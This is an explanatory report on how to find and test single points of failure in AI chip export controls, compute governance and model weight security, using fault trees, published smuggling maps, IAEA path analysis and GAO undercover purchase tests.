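# Single points of failure in compute governance, model weight security and export controls: how to find and test them

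## The three regimes and what counts as a single point of failure

Governments and AI developers use three main methods to limit who can build and hold the most capable AI systems. Export controls require a seller to get a licence before sending AI chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries and companies. Compute governance ("compute" means computing power) uses rules and technical measures to track where large numbers of AI chips are, who is using them and for what. Model weight security protects a trained model against theft. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it without paying to train it.

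Each of these regimes has many parts, such as laws, agencies, companies, pieces of hardware and passwords. A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone defeats the purpose of the whole regime. Finding one requires knowing what the parts are, and most of them can be identified by following a chip from design to use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which argues for governing AI through its hardware, traces this path. Firms design, make and test the chips, the chips accumulate in data centres, and developers train and run models there. Much of the law that applies along this path is American, because the United States applies its export rules to many advanced chips made abroad as well as at home.

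### From chip to model

The path begins with the machines that make chips. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light of very short wavelength, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted both advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the equipment rules a year later. The equipment controls are meant to prevent China from making the chips it is not allowed to buy.

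A company such as Nvidia then designs the chip. Export controls already apply at this stage, because performance thresholds decide which chips need a licence. The US measures performance as total processing performance (TPP). The designer has to work out whether a chip exceeds the thresholds. Designers have also built chips to fit the thresholds. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists several Nvidia processors modified for the Chinese market.

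A contract chipmaker, or foundry, manufactures the design, and a packaging and testing firm may finish it. Both have to detect customers who conceal a chip's purpose or the real buyer. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out extra checks for them. US rules presume that certain chips made with advanced processes are data-centre chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the ways to overcome that presumption depend on the designer's status or on a declaration about the finished chip by an approved manufacturer or packager.

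The server maker comes next, and it must also screen its buyers, because a foreign-made chip that falls under the US rules stays under them when it is built into a board or server. It must prevent controlled chips from leaving the factory inside machines whose paperwork describes ordinary hardware.

Servers may pass through resellers before they reach the final user, and the main danger at this stage is diversion, the movement of a controlled item to an unauthorised buyer, place or use. Sellers have to check more than the buyer's address, because under BIS guidance of 31 May 2026, summarised by Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other restricted countries needs a licence wherever the company itself is located. BIS can follow up with an end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that the item is where the buyer declared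 it to be. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that, after the sale, the controls depend on someone being able to verify the end use, detect diversion through third countries and keep restricted companies from renting equivalent chips, but do not themselves provide any of these abilities.

Export controls and compute governance overlap at the data centre. A US rule that BIS issued in November 2026 extends export controls to some remote access (renting computing power over a network). Compute governance has less law behind it. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and owners of very large clusters to report those clusters, but another order revoked it in January 2025. The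 United Kingdom tests models by agreement with their developers. Where such rules exist, developers and cloud companies do most of the daily work of finding out who is behind a large rental and whether a training run crosses a threshold.

Once the training run has produced the model, model weight security takes over. Export law briefly had a role too. In January 2025 BIS announced a licence requirement for exporting the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations (Wiley Rein, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025). Four months later BIS said it would not enforce the framework containing it, and the November 2026 rule removed the requirement. The main remaining barrier is the developer's own security, which has to stop both outside hackers and insiders. RAND, a US research organisation, grades this security from SL1, which protects against amateurs,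 to SL5, which protects against the most capable states.

### Why chips can be governed, and what that costs

Software and ideas are hard to control this way. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips differ from data, algorithms and trained models in four ways.

AI chips are detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of them, in buildings with conspicuous power and cooling equipment. One estimate put the number of data centres in the class above 100 megawatts at only about 140 in 2023. The chips are excludable because whoever holds one can disconnect a user, and two people cannot use the same computing capacity at once. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their specifications. Few firms make them. Taiwan's TSMC had about 90% of the contract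 market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, and three American companies dominated cloud computing outside China. These shares date from 2020 to 2023, but the technical barriers behind them change slowly. EUV machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Sastry and colleagues also give a reason to want control at this early stage. They argue that rules on the use of finished models cannot be enough, because a copy of a model runs on relatively few chips and regulators could not find every copy. Training needed far more hardware in one place, at least when they wrote. They concede that an owner could still put a data centre underground or inside an industrial site, and that a satellite picture of a data centre does not reveal which model is running in it.

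Concentration lets a regulator reach most of the market through a handful of firms, but it also makes the regulator dependent on those firms and their governments. If TSMC misjudges a customer, no second foundry checks that order. If the Netherlands stopped restricting ASML's exports, Washington would have no other EUV supplier to turn to. BIS is in a similar position on the government side, as the US agency that both writes and enforces the rules.

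The concentration is not permanent either. CSIS notes that the Chinese foundry SMIC reached 7-nanometre production in 2022 with older lithography machines, by splitting complex patterns into several simpler exposures. According to Ansari, manufacturing may disperse before chips with built-in governance functions are in wide use, because those functions would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely.

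### Single points, weak links and common causes

Whether a part is a single point of failure depends on what the regime is for. For example, a rule might require developers to report large training runs. Ansari found that the EU, US and UK arrangements all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. If the rule is meant to inform the regulator of every run above the threshold, the developer's report is a single point of failure, because no other part of the system would expose a false number.

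A weak link is a part that fails more easily than the rest, whether or not its failure alone defeats the regime. A small reseller that barely checks its customers is a weak link in export controls. It may let hundreds of servers reach prohibited users through dishonesty or carelessness, while the rest of the trade stays under control. It would be a single point of failure for a whole region if every server sold there passed through its warehouse and nobody checked afterwards.

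A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly separate safeguards. For example, a developer might encrypt its model weights, limit who can open the storage and log every access. If one administrator's account can release the encryption keys, change the permissions and delete the logs, a thief who obtains that account can defeat all three safeguards. Counting safeguards is therefore a bad way to judge a regime, because they may all depend on one credential.

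### Four kinds of single point of failure

Some single points of failure are technical components. Ansari compares designs for on-chip metering, hardware that would count a chip's computations so that a licence could cap them. One design puts a single "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure between the AI chip and everything outside it. This would be easier to protect physically, but Ansari says it creates a single point of failure. A competing design scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each able to block essential functions. No single block matters much, but all are exposed on the chip's surface. This design may also have a single point of failure if all the blocks accept licences signed with the same key, because whoever steals that key can unlock them all. Neither design had a working prototype when Ansari reviewed the field.

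Others are organisations, which are harder to duplicate than hardware. Nobody can quickly set up a second TSMC or BIS. An organisation can also fail while all its machines work, for instance because it has too few inspectors or its managers want to make a sale.

A legal definition can fail even when everyone complies with it. In October 2023 BIS barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries where the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly specify whether a chip in, say, Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies that could not buy the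 chips could therefore apparently rent them. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered such rentals, but that is hard to reconcile with how companies and their lawyers read it at the time. Better inspections would not have helped, because every chip could be at its declared location.

Political decisions are the fourth kind. In September 2025, BIS closed a loophole by extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) reports that, after trade talks with China, BIS suspended that rule in November until 10 November 2026. Two months later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. *AI export controls are not the best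 bargaining chip* (2026), a Chatham House comment, concludes that controls work only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them.

It is debatable whether such a decision is a failure. A government that relaxes a control may have changed its mind about the purpose, as elected governments are entitled to do. But for an ally or a company that relied on the control, the effect is the same as a breakdown. One decision can also affect more than one regime. In May 2025, a single BIS announcement suspended enforcement of both worldwide chip controls and the export control on model weights, because the same framework contained both.

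### How the regimes depend on one another

Chip controls work mainly by making it hard to train a leading model. Someone who steals the weights of a finished model doesn't need to train it. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but Sastry and colleagues observe that running a single copy takes far fewer than training. After a theft, export controls no longer keep the capability out of reach, but they can still limit its use at scale, since serving a model to millions of users takes a great deal of computing power.

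Diverted chips do comparable damage to compute governance. The most readily available monitoring data are the billing records that cloud companies already keep, which show which chips a customer used, for how long and with how much power. Ansari notes that these records cover only each company's own systems, not chips that an owner runs on its own premises. A smuggled server is likely to end up on such premises, where no cloud company checks the user's identity and nobody reports the training runs.

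Monitoring can create risks for the other regimes. Sastry and colleagues warn that detailed reports on who is training what may become a prime target for espionage once a regulator holds them. A single data centre might also hold chips under an export licence, report on its customers' use of them and store a developer's weights, so a corrupt manager there could undermine all three regimes.

Layering controls is a common recommendation. Chatham House argues that any single point of control will be circumvented, and proposes combining thresholds on training compute, limits on how people can query a model, and checks on who reaches frontier systems through the cloud. Getting around all of these at once is harder than getting around one, but only to the extent that they fail independently, which they do not if they all rely on the same data centre's customer records.

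### Why a leak is not yet a failure

Export controls leak, and Chatham House describes chip smuggling as reportedly widespread. CSIS says the controls are meant to raise the cost of competing until clusters built from smuggled, modified and domestic chips can no longer keep up with the largest training runs, and that a perfect embargo was never the goal. Chatham House is much more sceptical. It expects export controls on their own largely to fail, partly because developers such as China's DeepSeek have learned to do more with less hardware, but it accepts evidence that the controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies.

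The size of a leak has to be judged against the regime's stated purpose. Suppose a restricted developer needs 100,000 chips for a training run and smugglers deliver 10,000. A regime meant to prevent that run has succeeded, but one meant to keep every such chip out of a foreign army's hands has failed. National totals also conceal how chips are distributed. According to CSIS, a country far behind overall may still gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match its rivals. A modest leak that all goes to that laboratory can matter more than a larger one spread over hundreds of small buyers.

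Weight security can tolerate fewer failures than chip export controls. Chips leak one crate at a time and each crate adds a little, whereas a thief who gets a complete copy of the weights has the whole model and can copy it again at almost no cost. A regime for protecting weights can survive many attempted thefts and a good many partial ones, but one complete theft defeats it for that model.

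## Mapping a regime to find its single points of failure

A map of a regime shows how an adversary could defeat it and what stands in the way. Making one requires documents and interviews, not access to live systems, so it is an inexpensive first step before field tests. Engineers have long used such maps to find faults that could destroy a reactor or a spacecraft, and nuclear inspectors use them to work out how a government might obtain material for a bomb.

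### The procedure

The analyst first states the loss that the regime has to prevent, preferably with a quantity and a deadline. For example, the loss could be that a restricted company gains the use of 10,000 controlled chips within a year. "Controlled chips reach China" is too loose, because a single smuggled chip would count.

The next task is to list the adversary's routes to that loss, including lawful ones. The company might buy servers through a reseller, rent computing power abroad or have a front company order chips from a foundry. For model weights, a developer can start from RAND's published list of attack routes.

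The analyst then lists the safeguards on each route and what each one needs to work, such as a trained officer, a budget, a password, a legal definition or the cooperation of a foreign government. Finally, the analyst looks across all the routes for any need that appears more than once. In the invented example below, two routes have four safeguards in total, and all four rely on the same list of restricted companies.

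| Route | Safeguard | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Buying through a reseller | Seller's customer check | Sales staff; the list |
| Buying through a reseller | Customs inspection | Inspectors; honest paperwork; the list |
| Buying through a reseller | End-use check | A visiting officer; access to the site; the list |
| Renting abroad | Cloud company's customer check | Identity documents; the list |

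Software can help with the comparison when the network is large. For NSPDI's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis*, researchers at the University of Virginia used machine learning on trade data to identify critical companies and regions, and found the trade networks strongly centralised. This is a good way to find an organisation that many routes pass through, but it would not reveal that two customs agencies consult the same outdated list, because trade data do not record how officials make decisions.

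### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree is a formal way of drawing such a map. The analyst puts the loss at the top and works downwards to its causes, joining them with logical gates. An AND gate means that every cause below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, as the leading technical guide to the method.

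In the example, the tree has an OR gate at the top, because the company needs only one of the two routes to work. The buying route has an AND gate under it, because all three safeguards have to fail. Each safeguard can fail for a reason of its own or because the list does not name the buyer.

The main product of the tree is a collection of cut sets. A cut set is a set of failures that together cause the loss. It is minimal, as PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance* explains, if it would no longer be a cut set without any one of its members. Let S, C and V stand for the seller's check, the customs inspection and the end-use check failing for their own reasons, R for the cloud company's check failing for its own reasons, and L for a gap in the list. The company succeeds by buying if (S or L) and (C or L) and (V or L) all hold. It succeeds by renting if R or L holds. The two conditions together simplify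 to:

Loss = L, or R, or (S and C and V)

The minimal cut sets are therefore {L}, {R} and {S, C, V}. A cut set with one member is a single point of failure, so this regime has two. R is easy to spot because the rental route has only one safeguard, but L is easier to miss because the buying route appears to have three layers of protection.

ReliaSoft's *Minimal Cut Sets*, a software maker's guide, gives two rules of thumb. A system is less vulnerable to a long cut set than to a short one, and many cut sets indicate a more vulnerable system. Both rules help in reading a tree quickly, but the first can mislead if the members of a long set tend to fail together.

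A fault tree records failures of safeguards, so an analyst who builds one from a list of existing safeguards will leave out any route that has none. This gap matters for legal regimes. Chip rental, for example, apparently had no safeguard under the 2023 export rule. Open routes therefore need a separate entry on the map.

### How a shared cause changes the odds

Adding probabilities to the tree shows how much a shared dependency matters. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the seller's check fails with probability 0.2, the customs inspection with probability 0.3 and the end-use check with probability 0.5. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail on one attempt is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03.

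Now suppose there is also a probability of 0.1 that the list omits the buyer, and that this gap disables all three safeguards. Either the gap exists, or (with probability 0.9) it does not and all three have to fail for their own reasons:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.127

The adversary's chance of success is more than four times as high as before, and almost 80% of it comes from the list. Adding another safeguard helps little if it has the same weakness. A fourth check that fails half the time would reduce the adversary's chance only to about 0.114 if it used the same list, but would halve it to about 0.064 if it did not.

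Measuring each safeguard separately would not reveal the problem. With the list included, the three safeguards would fail in 28%, 37% and 55% of attempts. An analyst who measured these rates correctly and multiplied them would get about 0.057, less than half the true probability that all three fail. The analyst can find the error only by tracing what the safeguards depend on or seeing whether they fail in the same attempts.

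### The CSIS map of chip smuggling

*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (Harithas, CSIS, April 2024) is a map of this kind for smuggled AI chips. It divides the trade into four stages and 11 tactics. Harithas used his own judgement to rate each tactic's chance of evading detection, and describes his findings as mostly qualitative.

| Stage | Tactic | Chance of evading detection |
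|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Front, shell and dormant companies | Medium to high |
| Procurement | Surplus stock from small resellers | High |
| Customs evasion | Bribery | High |
| Customs evasion | Human carriers | Low |
| Customs evasion | Hiding chips in ordinary goods | Medium to high |
| Customs evasion | Hiding chips in electrical products | Medium to high |
| Customs evasion | Taking chips apart | High |
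| Port exit | Private couriers | Medium to high |
| Port exit | Hiding chips in another firm's container | High |
| Port exit | Submersible vessels | High |
| Transshipment | Moving goods through several countries | High |

The map is useful mainly for showing where smuggling is easiest to stop. Harithas concludes that detection becomes much harder once goods have left the first port. He therefore focuses his remedies on sellers and carriers before that point, although he also wants better detection at later ports. He also notes that seven of the 11 tactics rely on human weaknesses such as bribery and on poor customs facilities, which more advanced chip technology would not fix. Later evidence supports the map, especially its early stages. In press reports collected by CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, Chinese chip sellers described using several distributors, overseas shell companies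 and false labels.

Harithas calls the reliance on BIS a single point of failure. He argues that customs officers abroad need BIS to identify suspicious companies, and that BIS may not recognise the tactics smugglers use at a particular port. This is the same weakness as the shared list in the invented example, but he does not trace which safeguards rely on BIS. One of his cases suggests that some do not. In June 2023, Hong Kong customs officers X-rayed 15 containers declared as wood pulp and found integrated circuits worth $153.4 million. His account does not indicate that they needed BIS to tell them who the buyer was. BIS is clearly a weak point in his map, but he has not shown that its failure alone would defeat every other check.

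Harithas's claim that the risk of evasion rises almost exponentially with the length and complexity of a smuggling sequence is also questionable. A smuggler who has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent checks has only a 41% chance of passing all four (0.8⁴), so extra checks should make success less likely. A longer journey helps the smuggler if it hides the origin of the goods or allows a choice of badly guarded ports. Harithas describes both advantages, but he concedes that one poor forgery can expose a whole operation. His conclusion holds only if the advantages outweigh the added exposure, and his ratings cannot show that they do.

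Some ratings also measure the wrong thing for a regime meant to limit computing power. Taking a chip apart gets a high rating because inspectors are unlikely to recognise the pieces, but the process damages the chip and probably makes it unusable. A dismantled chip would contribute nothing to a training run, though it could matter if the regime were meant to prevent the copying of chip designs.

The largest omissions come from where the map starts and stops. It starts when a distributor or server maker sells a finished chip, so it leaves out foundries that make chips for disguised customers. It stops in transshipment, before anyone installs the chips or checks how they are used. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* sorts the gaps in the 2022 controls into technical blind spots, legal circumvention and illegal evasion. The smuggling map covers only illegal evasion, so it leaves out companies that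 rent chips abroad or buy chips designed to fall just under a threshold. Yet *Chinese chip smuggling presents fresh US challenges* (2024), published five months after the map, expected China's use of foreign data service providers with advanced chips to keep increasing.

An earlier map included part of the cloud business. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) described two ways to smuggle chips on a large scale. In one, many shell companies place small orders with distributors. In the other, a few front companies operate as real cloud providers, order in bulk from Nvidia or server makers, and send many of the chips to China. The shell companies exploit weak checks at many small sellers, while the cloud fronts have to pass stricter vetting but need to deceive only a few large sellers. Stricter checks by one group of sellers would therefore do little to stop smuggling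 through the other. But both routes pass through third countries, so export checks there could catch either.

### How nuclear inspectors map a state's routes to a weapon

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, routinely does this kind of mapping using a method called acquisition path analysis. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) defines it as a structured way to analyse the technically plausible paths by which a state could acquire nuclear material for a weapon. The IAEA uses it for states that have agreed to safeguards on all their nuclear material. The analysis covers acquiring the material but not building the weapon, and inspectors do not judge whether the state intends to follow any of the paths.

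In one of the IAEA's examples, a state has a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. The state could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at an undeclared facility, irradiate the targets in the declared reactor and extract plutonium from them at another undeclared facility. The IAEA sets a separate technical objective for detecting each of these four steps. Where possible, it identifies more than one safeguard that could meet each objective.

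It then sets priorities, partly by how many paths each objective covers. A step that appears on many paths is an efficient place to look for cheating. Similarly, a dependency that many safeguards share is a likely single point of failure. If inspectors concentrate on one step because every path crosses it, that step can become a single point of failure too, since cheating on any path can go undetected if inspection fails there. Detecting the step in several ways reduces that danger, provided the methods do not rely on the same data or access.

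*Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* presents a more mathematical version, which models a state's nuclear capabilities as a network, ranks all the plausible paths through it, and assesses the state's options for cheating or complying against the IAEA's options for detecting cheating. The IAEA has also standardised its own procedure. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool that assigns detection targets to the steps on a path and calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of inspections needed to meet them. By the end of 2022, the agency had prepared approaches based on path analysis for 133 states, according to its *Development of a Safeguards approach*.

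The chip maps have no comparable detection targets, and chips are harder to follow. Nuclear material usually has to go through several industrial processes before it is fit for a weapon, each of which gives inspectors something to detect, whereas a smuggled chip needs no further processing. Nuclear inspectors can also compare what they find with a state's declaration of its material. Grunewald and Aird wanted BIS to create a registry of controlled chips held outside the United States, which would provide a similar starting point.

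### How maps mislead

At first, even the nuclear system failed to cover an important route. In 1991 the world discovered that Iraq had a large secret nuclear programme, which safeguards had largely missed, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). The programme exposed gaps such as undeclared sites and foreign procurement. Inspectors could have followed every procedure at the declared sites and still missed it. The discovery helped bring about the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider inspection powers in states that accept it.

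Compute monitoring faces a similar problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and divides enforcement into three tasks: making sure monitored data centres follow the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. The proposals focus most on the first task. But inspecting monitored data centres, however well, doesn't stop someone from breaking the agreement in a hidden one that is large enough.

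Such sites are much harder to find when they are smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or more. A site equivalent to 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment much like a hospital's or supermarket's, and one equivalent to 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Deliberate concealment would make sites of any size harder to detect.

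Maps based on records also have gaps. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had obtained at least 56 of them between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips named in documents and says the true volume is almost certainly higher. The method works well for proving that a route exists, but a search for Nvidia chips will miss servers that a smuggler has labelled as toys.

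Probabilities can make a map look more certain than it is. Grunewald and Aird estimated that smugglers who aimed for large volumes could bring 5,500 advanced AI chips into China in 2025 if the US took no new countermeasures. Their 95% interval ran from 150 to 200,000, so even a correct estimate could support almost any policy. They acknowledged this uncertainty. Epoch AI, a research institute, says another forecast from late 2023, that larger-scale smuggling would follow, appears to have come true. In nuclear analysis, Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed methods of path analysis and historical evidence and found that estimates of how long a state would take to complete a path can also be very uncertain and biased.

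Giving up on calculation for that reason would be a mistake. NASA recounts that an early risk calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from quantitative risk analysis. It relied on qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986. A sensible compromise is to find the cut sets first, which requires no probabilities, and then try a range of numbers. In the invented example, the list is a single point of failure whether it has a gap 1% or 10% of the time. But the adversary's chance of success by buying is about 0.04 if the figure is 1% and 0.127 if it is 10%, so it would be worth finding out which is closer to the truth.

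A safeguard may also exist only on paper. For example, BIS might have the authority to carry out an end-use check but no officer to do it. The check would then always fail, and the three-member cut set {S, C, V} would shrink to {S, C}. With the other invented numbers unchanged and no gap in the list, the adversary's chance of succeeding by buying would double from 0.03 to 0.06. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments carry out the proposed controls successfully, so their results describe the best case for enforcement.

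The IAEA has encountered two versions of this problem. Its older inspection criteria listed activities without their objectives, so inspectors concentrated on completing the activities. The second and more serious version is losing access. The IAEA (2026) warned that the longer it could not verify Iran's declared nuclear material, the greater the risk that it could not give assurance that none had been diverted. An analyst's map of the regime would be badly wrong if it counted those inspections as working safeguards because the agreement provides for them.

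Finally, the adversary can adapt once a weak point is fixed. If one smuggling route succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, closing the better route reduces a smuggler's chance of success only to 50%, assuming the smuggler can switch. CSIS's *From Reaction to Strategy*, also by Harithas, describes smuggling networks that disappear and re-emerge faster than officials can deal with them. How easily they switch depends on the goods. A single freight box can hold 609 H100 chips, which leaves smugglers with many possible routes. One of ASML's most advanced EUV machines fills 13 truck-sized containers and needs extensive support after the sale, and Harithas finds far less evidence that such machines have been smuggled.

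## Choosing a test, and testing controls undercover

Mapping a regime means assuming how well each safeguard works, often by guessing. A stress test, a deliberate trial of the regime under adverse conditions, replaces some of these guesses with observations. Which test to use depends on which assumption is in doubt. An agency's files can show whether its officers carried out the required inspections, but finding out whether a seller would notice a false customer requires an attempted purchase.

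### Five kinds of test

The costs in this table are only a rough comparison, since each kind of test can be large or small.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Cost | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document audit | Skipped checks, staff shortages, contradictory rules | How staff respond to a convincing lie; anything nobody recorded | Low to moderate, mostly staff time | Access to files and officials |
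| Undercover purchase | Whether sellers and inspectors stop a false buyer | How often real adversaries use the same route | Moderate, or high for expensive goods | Investigators with legal cover; foreign partners if goods cross a border |
| Technical penetration test (an authorised attack on computer systems) | Whether attackers can get in, and whether defenders notice | Gaps in the law or in other organisations' systems | High, with specialists at work for months | Written consent from the owners of all systems in scope |
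| Scenario exercise | Unclear responsibilities, slow or conflicting decisions | Whether equipment and checks work as the players assume | Low to moderate | Agreement of the participants |
| Reconstruction of a real incident | How a whole chain of safeguards failed | Routes that nobody has discovered | Low with public records, higher with private ones | None for public records; legal powers or consent for the rest |

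For chip controls, most official tests have been document audits. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) assessed, among other things, whether BIS had checked on goods after they were shipped to China and Hong Kong. *Export Controls* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed BIS's staffing and how it exchanged information with other agencies. Outside government, C4ADS used reconstruction to trace the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under US scrutiny.

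None of this work used undercover buyers to test sellers. GAO has done that for other controlled goods, and its two best-documented tests found very different kinds of failure.

### Twelve items and a fictitious company

At the request of a House subcommittee, GAO investigators tried to buy sensitive technology inside the United States and send some of it abroad without a licence between May 2008 and June 2009. Kutz (2009), the head of GAO's investigations unit, presented the results to the subcommittee in *Military and Dual-Use Technology*.

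The investigators incorporated a front company with invented employees, gave it a website and rented commercial mailboxes as its address. They asked agencies what foreign governments and terrorists wanted, read past criminal cases, and then chose 12 items, seven dual-use (with both civilian and military applications) and five military. Seven of the 12 had already featured in export-control prosecutions.

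All 12 sellers were willing to supply the company. GAO spent about $14,300 on ten of the items, including an accelerometer suitable for smart bombs, a gyro chip that can steer missiles, a night-vision scope and an engine-monitoring computer for the F-16 fighter. One distributor lent the company two encrypted radios and offered the undercover investigator a job selling them. GAO obtained only a price quote for the remaining item, an oscilloscope, because it cost more than $7,500, but the seller confirmed that the sale would have gone through.

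Some sellers did check their customer. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing record, *Commercial Sales of Military Technologies* (2012), the man who sold the F-16 computer spent about four months on the sale. He looked up satellite images of the buyer's addresses, searched public records on the company and asked a police officer to run the buyer's name. The body-armour distributor noticed that the shipping and billing addresses differed, so it called the credit card company, which confirmed that the card was valid. But a distributor of infrared flag patches, which help soldiers recognise their own side at night, did not ask for the military identification that its agreement with the manufacturer required.

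The more careful checks failed for much the same reason as the careless ones. They mostly compared details that GAO had supplied with each other, and GAO had made those details consistent. Several sellers also collected a signed promise not to export the item. Kutz told the subcommittee that such promises prevent nothing, although prosecutors have used them afterwards to prove intent. The night-vision distributor even signed the company up as an authorised dealer, which let the company get around the distributor's policy of supplying only military and police customers.

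For the export stage, manufacturers provided non-working dummies of some items. GAO mailed them with false shipping documents to a country in Southeast Asia that terrorist groups and foreign governments use as a transit point. Police there confirmed that nobody had opened the packages, then sent them back. GAO named two items that got through, the gyro chip and the accelerometer, but said only that it had exported "a number" of dummies, so nobody can calculate a success rate for this half of the test.

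### What the 2009 result meant

Officials were not surprised. Several agencies told Kutz they had no practical way to find and search every package or traveller that carried controlled goods out of the country without raising suspicion. Commerce officials said they knew of real smugglers who used similar schemes. State Department officials pointed to their programmes for educating sellers, but agreed that it was hard to stop an item from leaving the country once someone had bought it legally.

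The purchases were legal. US law required a licence to export the items but barely restricted selling them inside the country. A seller had no duty to investigate a domestic buyer unless it knew or had reason to know that the buyer meant to export. Greg Walden, the subcommittee's senior Republican, remarked that "the scandal here may be what is legal, not what is illegal." In practice the controls relied on buyers to apply for a licence, backed by a small chance of a customs search. An audit of licence applications would have missed the problem, because a buyer like GAO's never applies.

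The House Committee on Energy and Commerce also heard why closing the gap would be difficult. A Commerce official said his department would have to examine whether it had the legal power to regulate domestic transfers. He put the domestic market for semiconductor goods alone at almost $40 billion a year. A maker of triggered spark gaps, high-voltage switches used mainly in machines that break up kidney stones, asked Congress not to obstruct medical buyers.

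The test had limits, some of which GAO stated. GAO did not test other countries' controls, and its investigators avoided private individuals and auction sites. They also had a small budget and a fairly simple cover story, but this strengthens the finding, because a foreign government could pay for a better cover story.

The small size of GAO's orders is a bigger weakness in its test. GAO bought one spark gap and obtained a quote for up to 100 more, but a quote doesn't show that a seller would have delivered a large order without asking questions. In 2003 the same manufacturer, PerkinElmer, had received an order for 200, thought the number far too high for the stated medical purpose, and told the authorities. It then shipped sabotaged parts, which investigators traced towards Pakistan, and the man behind the order went to prison. PerkinElmer also disputed GAO's description of the part as a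 nuclear detonator. Kutz replied that an indictment had described that exact model as usable for that purpose.

GAO chose items that it knew smugglers wanted and tried only one seller for each. It succeeded all 12 times, which is strong evidence that the route was open, but this result can't show what proportion of all sellers would have been deceived.

The documented changes afterwards were modest. The maker of the flag patches dropped the distributor that had skipped the identity check, and another distributor said it would consider voluntary controls on online sales. Ensign's *GAO Finds Gap in U.S. Export Controls* reports that Ellen Tauscher, the incoming State Department official for arms control, planned to review export policy, and that a senator urged her not to disadvantage American companies. The official summary of GAO's *Military and Dual-Use Technology* (2009) lists no recommendations,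 so GAO had nothing formal to follow up.

### An invented law enforcement agency

GAO's later test did lead to a documented repair. It targeted the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) programme that gives surplus military equipment to law enforcement agencies. GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2017) describes how investigators invented a federal agency, built it a website and applied by email in late 2016. Programme staff asked them to correct the form and to say which law had established the agency, and the investigators made one up. Staff approved the agency in early 2017 without telephoning anyone or visiting its supposed address.

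Less than a week after the investigators requested equipment, DLA approved the transfer of more than 100 items worth an estimated $1.2 million. They included night-vision goggles, simulated rifles and simulated pipe bombs, some of which could become lethal with commercially available parts. An investigator collected the items from three warehouses. Staff at two of them did not check his identification, and one site gave him 51 infrared illuminators instead of the 48 he had asked for.

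Unlike the sellers in 2009, the DLA warehouse staff had broken a rule, because DLA's guidance required valid identification at collection. But following the rule would probably not have helped much. The investigator carried false identification that matched genuine approval papers, and he still left the remaining warehouse with the goods. The approval office was the single point of failure, because once it had accepted the invented agency, later checks could only confirm that the collector belonged to it.

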